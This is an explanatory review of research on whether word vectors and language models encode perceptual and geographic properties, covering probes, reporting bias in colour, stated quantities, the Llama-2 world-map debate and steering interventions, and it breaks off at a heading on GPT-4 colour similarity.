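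| Word | Vector (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (2, 1) | (6 + 4) / 5 = 2.0 |
| tiger | (0, 5) | (0 + 20) / 5 = 4.0 |
| horse | (5, 2) | (15 + 8) / 5 = 4.6 |

In the full space, the horse is closer to the mouse (3.2) than to the tiger (5.8), but on the line it is correctly placed next to the tiger.

Small changes to the formula can change the result. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) uses the cosine between s and the noun's vector, which also divides by that vector's length. In the example, the cosines are 0.89 for the mouse, 0.85 for the horse and 0.80 for the tiger, so the mouse would rank as the largest of the three.

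Grand and colleagues used GloVe vectors and chose three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They averaged the nine possible differences between vectors from opposite ends to get a line for the scale, because a line from a single pair depends too much on the choice of words. For comparison, they asked 25 people per test to rate things on a slider. The final set had 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size and cities by cost.

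The median correlation between the scores and the average ratings was 0.47. Each person's ratings correlated with the average of other people's ratings at a median of 0.76, so a perfect correlation was not attainable. The highest correlation, 0.94, was for first names by gender. The method worked for danger and gender in every category, but for intelligence only in some. It failed for cities by cost (−0.15) and professions by location (−0.12). In 21 of the 52 combinations of category and property, at least one of the two measures of agreement was not significant.

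The second measure is the share of pairs that have the same order in the scores and the ratings. Its median was 65 per cent. Grand and colleagues divide this by the corresponding figure for people, 73 per cent, and report that the method reaches about 90 per cent of the upper limit. This overstates the method's performance, because coin flips would reach 50/73, or 68 per cent. The method is about 15 points above chance and people are 23 points above it, so the method achieves roughly two thirds of the possible improvement, which is still a good result for a method that uses only a subtraction and a dot product.

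Both ends of the line are necessary. The median correlation fell to 0.18 when Grand and colleagues projected onto the "big" end alone, and to zero with the "small" end alone. "Big" and "small" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors share a lot that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The results also do not depend only on obvious cases like whales and mice. Among the 31 combinations that worked on both measures, leaving out the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50, but people also agreed less about the remaining items.

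The ratings are a weaker reference than CIELAB or a recorded trajectory because they record what people believe about size, not size itself. This usually makes little difference, since people know that horses are bigger than mice. But size was also one of the properties on which the vectors matched ratings of mythological creatures. Dragons have no real size to measure, so the vectors can only match what people have read and heard about them. The same could be true for animals, and a correlation with ratings cannot rule it out.

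### Properties that people list

Semantic projection requires a pair of opposites, but many properties, such as having whiskers, have no opposite. For these, researchers use property norms, which are collections of what people write when asked to describe a thing. One such collection, from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) in Cambridge, contains descriptions of 638 things by 123 people.

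Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, trained a separate linear probe for each property to predict from a static embedding whether a thing has it. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and the recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. Properties of perception scored lower than functions and category memberships. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the medians ran from 8 to 24 points for GloVe vectors trained on web pages and from 7 to 21 for Word2Vec. For GloVe vectors trained on an encyclopedia and news, it ran from −1 to 16, so the difference could be zero.

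Several properties were recovered badly, with scores below 50 per cent, including being chewy, solid, high-pitched, triangular or curved, and having a string. But "is juicy", "is hard" and "smells nice" scored above 50 per cent, as did having a clasp, a shell or whiskers, so a property is not difficult to recover just because it is perceptual. Many of the visual properties that scored well name a part, such as legs or an engine, perhaps because writers mention parts when the parts do something.

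The GloVe and Word2Vec vectors came from different algorithms and different texts, yet their scores for individual properties correlated at 0.83. Their shared weaknesses may mean that text contains little information about these properties. They may also mean that the property lists used to train the probes are poor. People who describe a falcon write that it is a bird but don't add that it is an animal, so a probe trained on the raw list has to learn that falcons are not animals.

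In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) checked the negative examples partly by logic and partly by asking crowdworkers. With Word2Vec vectors, the properties "yellow" and "red" scored much lower than "dangerous" and "used in cooking". They tentatively conclude that the vectors encode how things interact with the world but not what they look like.

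F1 exaggerates this contrast. A probe that labels every example positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of examples that are positive, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The third column of the table gives this F1, calculated from Sommerauer and Fokkens's example counts.

| Property | Positive examples (%) | F1 of always "yes" | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
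| yellow | 26 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| red | 27 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| dangerous | 63 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| used in cooking | 70 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| made of wood | 24 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| has wheels | 18 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The scores for "yellow" (0.47) and "dangerous" (0.88) differ mostly because the two properties are not equally common in the test. The neural network beats the trivial answer by more for "yellow" (0.23) than for "dangerous" (0.11), although "dangerous" had less room for improvement. The probes clearly succeeded on "has wheels", correctly accepting a unicycle and rejecting a sled. Their apparent success on "made of wood" is less certain, because many of the negative examples are animals and food, so a probe could do well just by telling furniture from animals.

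Sommerauer and Fokkens report some of their lowest scores for weight. On the uncorrected lists, "is heavy" reached an F1 of 0.17 with the linear probe and 0.21 with the network. One reason may be that heavy things have little else in common. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.15, compared with 0.50 for juicy things, which are nearly all fruit. This can't be the whole explanation, because dangerous things are almost as varied (0.21) but scored 0.57 and 0.59 on the same lists.

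*A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) also found that word vectors are less likely to encode perceptual and spatial information than social and cognitive information. Its reference data record how much an attribute matters to a concept, but not necessarily the attribute's value. A vector could therefore do well on colour by encoding that colour is important for bananas, without encoding that they are yellow.

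*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) used a related method that gives each property its own vector, trained to lie close to the GloVe vectors of the things that have the property. For each new word, it took as many of the nearest properties as people had listed for that word. People had listed 44 per cent of these properties in CSLB and 35 per cent in the older McRae norms. The true figures are probably higher, since the lists are incomplete. However, the ten nearest properties for "dragon" include both "is big/large" and "is small", and those for "avocado" include both "is green" and "is red". The vectors evidently contain the information that dragons have a noteworthy size, but this method doesn't recover which size. Semantic projection avoids the problem by subtracting the vector for one opposite from the vector for the other.

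### Pictures and text on the same list

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models, including some that process only images. Gaps in the lists were again a problem. The McRae norms, for instance, list teeth as a property of tigers but not of cats. Oneata and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each of 1,854 objects has each of 278 properties. They represented each object by its name for the language models and by the average vector of several photographs for the image models.

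The score, called selectivity, is F1 minus the F1 of a guesser who knows only how common the property is. This is a weaker control than training a probe on shuffled labels. GloVe scored 39.1 and fastText 40.2. Of the models that compute hidden states, DeBERTa v3 scored 45.5 and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 49.8. Swin-V2, an image model trained without text, scored 47.0. The image half of SigLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, scored 50.1, and an untrained SigLIP scored 15.4.

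The image models did about as well as the language models even on facts that one would expect to find only in text, such as what an object is for. Oneata and colleagues suggest that a probe can succeed on such properties by detecting a broad category of object. For example, nearly everything that tastes good is food, and food is easy to recognise in a photograph, so a probe for "tastes good" can succeed by detecting food. Consistent with this, almost every model did better on properties whose objects mostly belong to one broad category, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.6 for most models. "Is a mammal" was the easiest property and "different sizes" the hardest.

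The same suspicion applies to the older studies of static embeddings. A good probe for "is heavy" should be able to separate a bowling ball from a football and an anvil from a lampshade, but a score averaged over all objects doesn't measure whether a probe can do this.

The comparison between static embeddings (GloVe and fastText) and hidden states is flawed because only the hidden states can include information from the sentences used in the test. Oneata and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over ten sentences written by GPT-4o. If one of them mentions a "heavy iron anvil", the hidden state for "anvil" may contain the weight because the sentence supplied it.

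### Green bananas

Property norms and text both record what people bother to mention. The resulting reporting bias is easiest to measure for the colours of objects. People usually call a yellow banana just a banana, so "green banana" occurs 332 per cent more often than "yellow banana" in the Google Books collection (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021, *The World of an Octopus*).

Paik and colleagues asked whether language models inherit this bias. They had crowdworkers rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of the eleven basic colours, and turned the answers into a colour distribution for each object. The resulting dataset, CoDa, has 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can be almost any colour, such as shirts. Colour is mentioned less often in text when it is more predictable. In Google Books, a colour word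 accompanies objects with one typical colour 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that can be almost any colour.

Paik and colleagues then had versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT fill in sentences like "Most bananas are [blank]". The models' preferences correlated at 0.63 with the counts of colour-object pairs in Google Books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. (Each figure averages two rank correlations.) The models therefore reflected how often writers mention a colour more closely than how the objects look. They conclude that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text.

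Results from larger models soon contradicted the word "inherently". In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran CoDa on GPT-3 and PaLM, text-only models with up to 175 billion and 540 billion parameters respectively. The table shows the results for GPT-3 with five solved examples in the prompt. The model sizes in the table are outside estimates.

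| Source of the answers | Most typical colour correct (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text counts alone | 36.3 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3, 0.35 billion | 20.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 28.8 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 42.4 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 63.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As the models grow, their answers at first agree more with both the counts and people's judgments. With the last increase in size, only agreement with people keeps rising. On objects with a single typical colour, where reporting bias should lower accuracy most, the largest GPT-3 was right 82 per cent of the time and the largest PaLM 81 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the counts.

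Text may state the properties of objects more often than the counts suggest, which would partly explain how models learn them. Paik and colleagues counted a colour only when it came before the object in a sequence of two or three words, so their method would miss "The banana had turned yellow" or a children's book that goes through the colours of fruit. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about longer passages, and add that large models may have learned what "most" means, which would steer them away from the exceptions. If a model used all of this evidence, its answers would differ from the pair counts but still reflect its training text faithfully.

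Results also depend on how the question is asked. The largest PaLM gave the right colour 42.6 per cent of the time with no examples in the prompt and 64.9 per cent with five. The examples can't have taught it the colours of hundreds of other objects, so they must have helped it use what it had already learned. Some of the smaller models' errors may likewise reflect a failure to answer the question asked rather than a lack of knowledge.

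CoDa tests only which colour word goes with which object. Liu and colleagues point out that a model could pass without representing where colours lie relative to one another. The colour-space experiments study those relations.

No published study seems to have repeated CoDa on the models of 2025 and 2026, though it would be surprising if they did worse than GPT-3. Researchers who study reporting bias have moved on to harder cases. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studies models trained on captioned images and deliberately leaves out colour. A black shoe and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from any object and apply it to others, even if a particular pairing of colour and object is rare. Scenes from before a game and before an exam look nothing alike, so "before" is harder to learn from pictures.

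Identifying the colour of an object in an image is a different task from knowing its typical colour, and models do much worse at it. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored around 30 per cent on questions about the colours of objects in images. We can infer little from these scores about whether the models associate bananas with yellow.

### Shape, material and relative size

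Zhang and colleagues extended the colour test to shape and material. They took the typical colours, shapes and materials of objects from Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with human descriptions, and tested BERT alongside models trained on both images and text, including Oscar. With hand-written prompts, BERT chose the right shape from twelve options only 6.7 per cent of the time. They attribute this to reporting bias, since Wikipedia mentions shapes less often than colours or materials.

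But optimising the prompts on training examples, instead of writing them by hand, raised BERT's accuracy on shape from 6.7 to 76.1 per cent without changing the model itself. Some of the gain may come from learning which shapes are common in the dataset, but the lower figure was clearly a poor measure of the information about shape in BERT's vectors. With the optimised prompts, Oscar was well ahead of BERT on colour (67.9 against 47.4 per cent) and material (66.2 against 45.2), and slightly ahead on shape (81.3 against 76.1).

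Pictures can give a biased impression of an object's colour, as text can. Wikipedia mentions blue with "penguin" more often than any other colour, because there is a species called the blue penguin. In Visual Genome, a mouse is usually black, because most of the mice in the photographs are computer mice. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found that a collection of 2.3 billion image captions shares the bias of other text, so unbiased captions cannot explain why models trained with images do better on colour.

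To test knowledge of size, Zhang and colleagues sorted objects into five groups, from tiny (such as pills) to huge (such as mountains). A model is given the sentence "[X] is larger than [Y]" with X filled in, and it ranks the candidates for Y. The score measures how well the ranking separates smaller objects from larger ones. BERT scored 80.0 and Oscar 79.5 with "larger" in the sentence, and 67.1 and 67.7 with "smaller". Training with images, which helped with colour and material, made almost no difference for size.

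These scores are less impressive than they look. If X is a mountain, nearly every other object is smaller, so even a random ranking would be largely right. A model could also get a perfect score by ranking all the objects from smallest to largest regardless of X. This would require it to represent each object's size but not to compare two objects.

Zhang and colleagues also projected the objects onto the line from "small" to "large". In BERT, Oscar and the image-text model CLIP, groups of larger objects generally landed further towards "large", but the trend sometimes failed for the largest objects. They suspect that the "huge" group, which includes houses and pools, breaks the trend because people do speak of a small house or a small pool. Adjectives of size usually compare a thing with others of its kind, so a "small" house is small for a house. This may limit how well any scale built from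 such adjectives can recover physical size across different kinds of object.

### Stated quantities

Text also gives sizes and weights as numbers. To use them, a model has to represent the quantity in a phrase such as "5,000 kilograms" and connect a word such as "elephant" with a quantity of about that size. Either is possible without the other. GloVe's vectors can put elephants near the "big" end of a line from "small" to "big" without using numbers, and a calculator can convert kilograms to grams but has no information about what an elephant weighs.

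Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, test only the first ability, using 24 embedding models. These models turn a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine can find related texts. If the vectors reflected physical distance, "2 meters" would be closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters", and "1 meter" would have almost the same vector as "100 centimeters".

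One study compared phrases with metres, kilograms, litres and seconds over several ranges of numbers, including negative ones (which make little sense for kilograms). For each phrase, it ranked the others by cosine similarity and by true distance, then computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average over all models was 0.36, meaning that 68 per cent of pairs were in the right order, and the best model reached 0.50. Scores by unit ranged only from 0.34 for kilograms to 0.37 for seconds. Model size also made little difference, with three versions of Qwen3-Embedding, of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scoring 0.38, 0.40 and 0.37.

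Both of the models that Opitz and Michail examine most closely rated "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", presumably because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike. The smallest Qwen model gave "one" a high similarity to "1" but also to "0". Conversions between units were also unreliable, though the same model did fairly well with seconds and milliseconds, with a similarity of about 0.9.

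Opitz and Michail conclude that similarity in these models largely follows spelling, though how far depends on the model. For EmbeddingGemma, the similarities matched the overlap in characters far better (51.6) than the closeness of the numbers (3.3). For the older all-MiniLM-L6-v2, they matched the closeness of the numbers slightly better (28.1) than the overlap in characters (21.0).

As with colour, a low tau doesn't prove that the information is missing, so Opitz and Michail also trained a linear probe to predict how far apart two quantities are. On held-out phrases, this raised the average tau by only 0.03, from 0.33 to 0.36. The largest gain was 0.12, several models did worse, and none exceeded 0.52. They conclude that the problem is not just badly calibrated similarity.

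Their probe may be too weak for that conclusion. It takes the absolute difference between the two vectors in each dimension and can only weight the dimensions. Suppose each vector has two entries whose sum is an object's length in metres. The length changes by 2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but not at all from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The absolute differences are (1, 1) in both cases, so the probe has to make the same prediction. A probe that added the entries of each vector first and then compared the sums would make no mistakes. Semantic projection works in this order, so it would be the more natural test. The result shows only that reweighting the dimensions doesn't fix the problem.

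The benchmark also does not test whether a chatbot can convert metres into centimetres. Opitz and Michail tested vectors made for retrieval, and even the models built from language models were trained further to place similar texts close together. That training puts little pressure on a model to keep 2.5 closer to 3 than to 7.5. A generative model can process the number and the unit over many layers and write out intermediate steps before it answers, which the cosine between two finished vectors does not measure.

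## Can word association alone explain a successful probe?

A probe for "tastes good" can succeed by detecting food, and a probe for a city's latitude might succeed similarly. Writers mention snow and fjords near the names of northern cities, and monsoons and dengue fever near the names of tropical ones. A linear probe that weights traces of these associations could predict latitude fairly well even if nothing in the model resembled a map. Testing the probe on new cities wouldn't expose this, because their names appear near much the same words. Shuffling the labels wouldn't expose it either, as with the colour chips.

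The most direct control is to fit the same probe to static embeddings, which record little more than which words occur together. If they score as well as a language model's hidden states, the probe's success isn't evidence that the model contains more than word association. On colour words, fastText embeddings did about as well as the language models. The most thorough comparison of this kind covers places and dates, which, like colours and weights, people can establish independently of text.

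### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2, a family of text-only models, the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea". They took the hidden state at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. For places it had not been fitted on, the probe explained 88 per cent of the variance with the 7-billion-parameter model and 91 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter model. A similar probe predicted the year historical figures died, explaining 79 to 84 per cent of the variance. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

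Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or "grounded representations that reflect the real world". They concluded that the models learn grounded representations and have the "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning an internal model of the processes behind the text.

They also described a way in which the probe could mislead. Suppose the hidden state contains only a yes-or-no feature m_c for each country *c*, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. The probe can then compute

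predicted latitude = Σ_c m_c φ_c

where φ_c is the average latitude of the country's places in the training data. Lyon and Marseille would both land in the middle of France, which looks fine on a map of the world. But the model would contain only a list of countries, and the probe would have learned their positions from the labels, much as the colour map could learn the positions of colour words from the naming data.

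### The same probe on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with the same places, train-test split and kind of probe, but used static embeddings instead of hidden states. Averaging each name's word vectors gave an R² between 0.47 and 0.59, depending on the embedding and the coordinate. A probe can therefore explain about half of the variance in location before any network processes the name.

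To see what the probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to the names of places in one part of the world. British spellings such as "organising" and "centred" were closer to eastern places, while "ucla" and "purdue" were closer to western ones. These examples are only illustrative, since they are the strongest correlations among nearly 16,000 words, but a probe could combine many such associations.

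Averaged word vectors are identical for places that share a name, such as the Australian state, the Canadian city and the African lake called Victoria. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it shares links with. The table compares the methods on the places that have such a vector. The last column gives the correlation between predicted and true coordinates after subtracting each country's average from both. Figures separated by a slash are for latitude and longitude.

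| Vectors | R² | Median error (km) | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| fastText, average of the name's words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.12 / 0.08 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
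| Pythia-2.8B, hidden state | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B, hidden state | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 |

Llama-2-7B scored about 0.88 on the full set of places, the same as in Gurnee and Tegmark's work. The article vectors close most of the gap between word averages and Llama, and nearly all of it for the year of death, where they score 0.80 and Llama scores 0.82.

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia, a smaller language model, on coordinates. They do match on R², but the typical error is twice as large for the article vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted to be on the wrong side of the globe can outweigh many good predictions. Pythia apparently makes more of these large errors but is usually much closer.

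The article vectors also have an advantage over the language models, because each belongs to a place that has already been identified, whereas Llama has to infer from the name alone which Victoria is meant. The articles also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz therefore treats the result as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's success once the place is known.

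The language models' input embeddings are no better than the static ones. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's layer-0 vectors over all the tokens of a name, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. Most of Llama's advantage over the static embeddings must therefore come from its later layers processing the name.

### Countries or coordinates

Differences between countries account for about 96 per cent of the variance in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude. Guessing that each place is at the average position of the places in its true country would therefore give an R² of about 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than Llama's 0.88, so Llama's score doesn't require any information about where a place lies within its country.

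In the table, the correlations within countries are low for every kind of vector, and Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country. Some answers from language models also suggest that they sort places by country. According to *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how models handle geographic coordinates, models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, but Toronto is almost two degrees further south. On questions of this kind, accuracy rose from 70 to 100 per cent when the prompt included the coordinates, though the whole set has only 22 questions.

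But the low correlations understate what Llama's hidden states contain. A probe that minimises the squared error over the whole world gains very little from putting Lyon north of Marseille, because differences within countries make up only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance. Barenholtz also removed everything that linearly predicted the country from the hidden states, then fitted a new probe to the rest. This probe could use only the differences within countries, and the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed whatever static word vectors could predict. So most of Llama's ordering of places within countries doesn't come from averaged word vectors, although the article vectors might account for more of it.

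Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted a probe to places in the United States alone, and it reached an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B. Barenholtz didn't analyse these places, so there is no static score to compare with. Group membership could explain this result too, with states instead of countries. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that many of the features a linear probe can read from Llama for these places single out individual states. Within New York City, where such groups are harder to find, the R² was only 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.36 for the largest.

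The argument is weaker for dates. Barenholtz finds that knowing a person's century is enough for an R² of 1.00 on the year of death, and that no representation orders people well within a century. But a century is itself a range of years, which is the quantity the probe predicts, whereas a country is not a range of latitudes. Placing people in the right century over a span of nearly 2,800 years gives a fairly good timeline. Llama's median error is 95 years, so it doesn't reliably do even that.

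### Leaving out whole regions

If the probe has learned a separate position for each country, it should fail on a country missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing scores 0.5 and lower is better. For the largest Llama, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might also have features for groups that cross borders, such as the Alps or the Arab world.

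When Barenholtz held out whole continents, R² was below zero for every representation, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. For Llama, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude.

For longitude, this test is too hard to be informative, because even a model that stored a perfect globe would fail it. Suppose a model stored each place on the equator as the point (cos λ, sin λ), where λ is the longitude. If a linear probe learns from places spread evenly between 0 and 150 degrees east, the best straight-line fit predicts about 57 degrees east for a place at 90 degrees west, an error of 147 degrees. When the Americas were left out of the probe's training data, the median error there was 152 degrees for Llama and 142 for GloVe. A fairer test would have the probe predict positions in three dimensions.

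This explanation doesn't work for latitude, which is close to a linear function of height on a globe except near the poles. The probe's failure on latitude is evidence against a map that a linear probe could extend to new continents, but not against a map with a more complicated shape.

Holding out periods of history separated the representations more clearly. Llama had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, whereas GloVe, Word2Vec and the article vectors were all below zero. The language models scored poorly, but on this test their representations contained some useful information that the static vectors lacked.

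### Association as a source of structure

So far, the comparison has treated word association and a representation of the world as rivals. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to doubt that they are. They start from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year:

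P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

P(i) is the frequency of month *i*, and C is a function that falls with distance. They prove that a method like Word2Vec then arranges the months in waves. The two largest components of the vector for month *m* are proportional to

cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12)

If January is month 0, it lies at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0), so the months form a circle. Years in history don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives a curved line, and a linear probe can read the year from it. Both shapes appear in static embeddings and in large language models.

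The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to the many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, that also vary with the season, so that each month's position depends on a large part of the vocabulary. The seasons affect what people write about, so their order is reflected in the vectors. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including the one that relates musical chords, and derives the circle of fifths from it.

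A colour wheel would emerge in the same way if how often two colour words occur together depended only on the distance between their hues on the wheel. It probably depends on other things too, since "red" and "blue" occur together so often. This may be one reason why the match is looser for colours than for months.

Barenholtz's result therefore undermines the use of a successful probe as evidence that a language model has an internal model that goes beyond word association. As Barenholtz says, it doesn't show that such a model is absent. It also doesn't weaken the claim that the structure of word representations matches the structure of the world, because if distances between words mirror distances between things, they do so in GloVe as much as in Llama. Søgaard's argument depends on text preserving the arrangement of the world, and the success of static embeddings suggests that text preserves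 a good part of it.

### Changing the vector and watching the answer

Showing that a model uses what a probe finds still requires an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this on a small scale by fixing the output of a single unit in Llama-2-7B that tracked release dates. This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book, while fixing any of nine other units did not. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, reported that changing the spatial representations of two older models affected their performance on a geographical task. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) describes directions that shift a model's answers about birth years and similar facts, but with large side effects on other quantities.

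In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed a language model for the relative positions of objects. They wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table" with 61 objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front, behind), and recorded the hidden states of a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters. A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly. When they reduced the probe's directions to three dimensions, opposite relations pointed in roughly opposite directions, as they do in physical space.

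Diagonal positions also seemed to fit. The sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" pointed in almost the same direction as the vector for "diagonally above and right". The average cosine for four such combinations was 0.99, but only 0.40 in the full space. Some agreement is expected anyway, because the diagonal description contains both words.

For the intervention, Tehenan and colleagues took a direction v for one relation and added it to the hidden state h at the last token, just before the model answered:

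h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Tehenan and colleagues then asked where the object was and counted a success if the answer contained the intended word. Out of 100 trials for each word, "above", "below" and "left" succeeded in all 100, "right" in 79, "in front" in 62 and "behind" in 5. Overall, 74.3 per cent of trials succeeded. They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but this can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

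They conclude that the model uses its spatial representation to answer. A simpler possibility is that the push makes the word "above" more likely. The direction comes from sentences that contain the word, they add it right before the model answers, and they count the answer as a success if it contains the word. A better test would require a different word in the answer. If the model now represents the cup as above the table, it should also answer "below" when asked where the table is relative to the cup. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show how easily any push of that size changes the answer, but the main results don't include them.

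The direction in *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) is less open to this objection because it separates the object being located from the object used as a reference, rather than "left" from "right". In models that process images as well as text, a direction found on artificial pictures made answers about pairs of objects in photographs more consistent, without further tuning.

Modell's experiment on release dates avoids the problem differently, by changing the hidden state at the end of the title instead of just before the answer. It used 1,400 songs, films and books from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, and a different vector for each target year from 1950 to 2020. The model's answers shifted towards the target year, most strongly for changes at layers 8 and 14. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had vanished by layer 20, presumably because the model had by then copied the date from the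 title to later tokens. A probe can read the date from the later layers just as well, even though the information there no longer affects the answer.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar mismatch for numbers, and did test random directions for comparison. In early layers, pushing the hidden state along a direction for magnitude changed the model's comparisons 4.1 times as much as pushing it in random directions. In later layers, where the arrangement of the vectors matched the magnitudes best, the ratio was only 1.2. The vectors for lengths and durations were also arranged by size, on a logarithmic scale, yet the two main models did no better than chance when asked to compare lengths or durations.

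Interventions can also tell apart two ways of getting the same answer. To decide whether 3 metres is longer than 200 centimetres, a model could work out both lengths and compare them. It could also compare the numbers and the units separately:

log(3/200) + log(1 m / 1 cm) ≈ −1.82 + 2 = 0.18

The logarithms are to base 10, and a positive sum means that 3 metres is longer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) replaced parts of a small Qwen model's hidden state. Replacing the parts that encode these two differences changed the model's answers as predicted more often than replacing parts that encode the overall lengths. The overall lengths still had some effect. So a model can compare lengths correctly while relying mainly on something other than a single internal scale of length.

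*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges colours on a bowl-shaped surface by hue and lightness. Moving the hidden state from one colour towards another smoothly changed the name the model gave for a hex code, the six-character code that web designers use for a colour. This comes close to shifting "red" towards "orange" and checking the answers. But the answer is still a colour word, and text often pairs hex codes with names, so the model may be using learned pairings of codes and names rather than anything about how the colours look.

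*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of moving a model's hidden state from one weekday to another, in a straight line or along the curve on which the weekdays lie. The model's answers passed through the days in order along the curve but jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight line. Both routes start and end at the same points, so the difference must come from the arrangement in between. The same control would help with colours, where one could check whether the answers pass through orange on the way from red to yellow only when the route follows the surface on which the colours lie.

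| Claim | Control it requires |
|---|---|
| The vectors contain information about a property | New items, and a comparison with shuffled labels |
| The language model adds something to word association | The same probe on static embeddings of the same items, with vectors for identified entities where names are ambiguous |
| The vectors order things within groups as well as between them | Correlations after subtracting group averages, with a probe fitted to the differences within groups |
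| The arrangement extends beyond the probe's training examples | Predictions for whole countries, colours or kinds of object missing from the training data, using a scale that a linear probe can extend |
| The model uses the property when it answers | Changes to the hidden state, compared with random changes of the same size and scored on answers that don't repeat the steered word |

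## Asking a model for perceptual judgments

The companies that run the strongest models don't let outsiders read the hidden states, so nobody outside OpenAI can fit a probe to GPT-4. But anyone can ask it how similar two colours are, or how strongly the word "kick" is associated with the legs, and compare its answers with people's. Unlike a successful probe, a close match shows that the model has used some relevant information.

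It is harder to say what that information was. Web pages contain many hex codes, often next to the names of the colours. Textbooks explain how to calculate the difference between two colours. Psychologists have published tables of ratings for tens of thousands of words, and a model may have seen those too. A study of this kind therefore has to separate judgment from recall and arithmetic.

### Colour similarity in GPT-4

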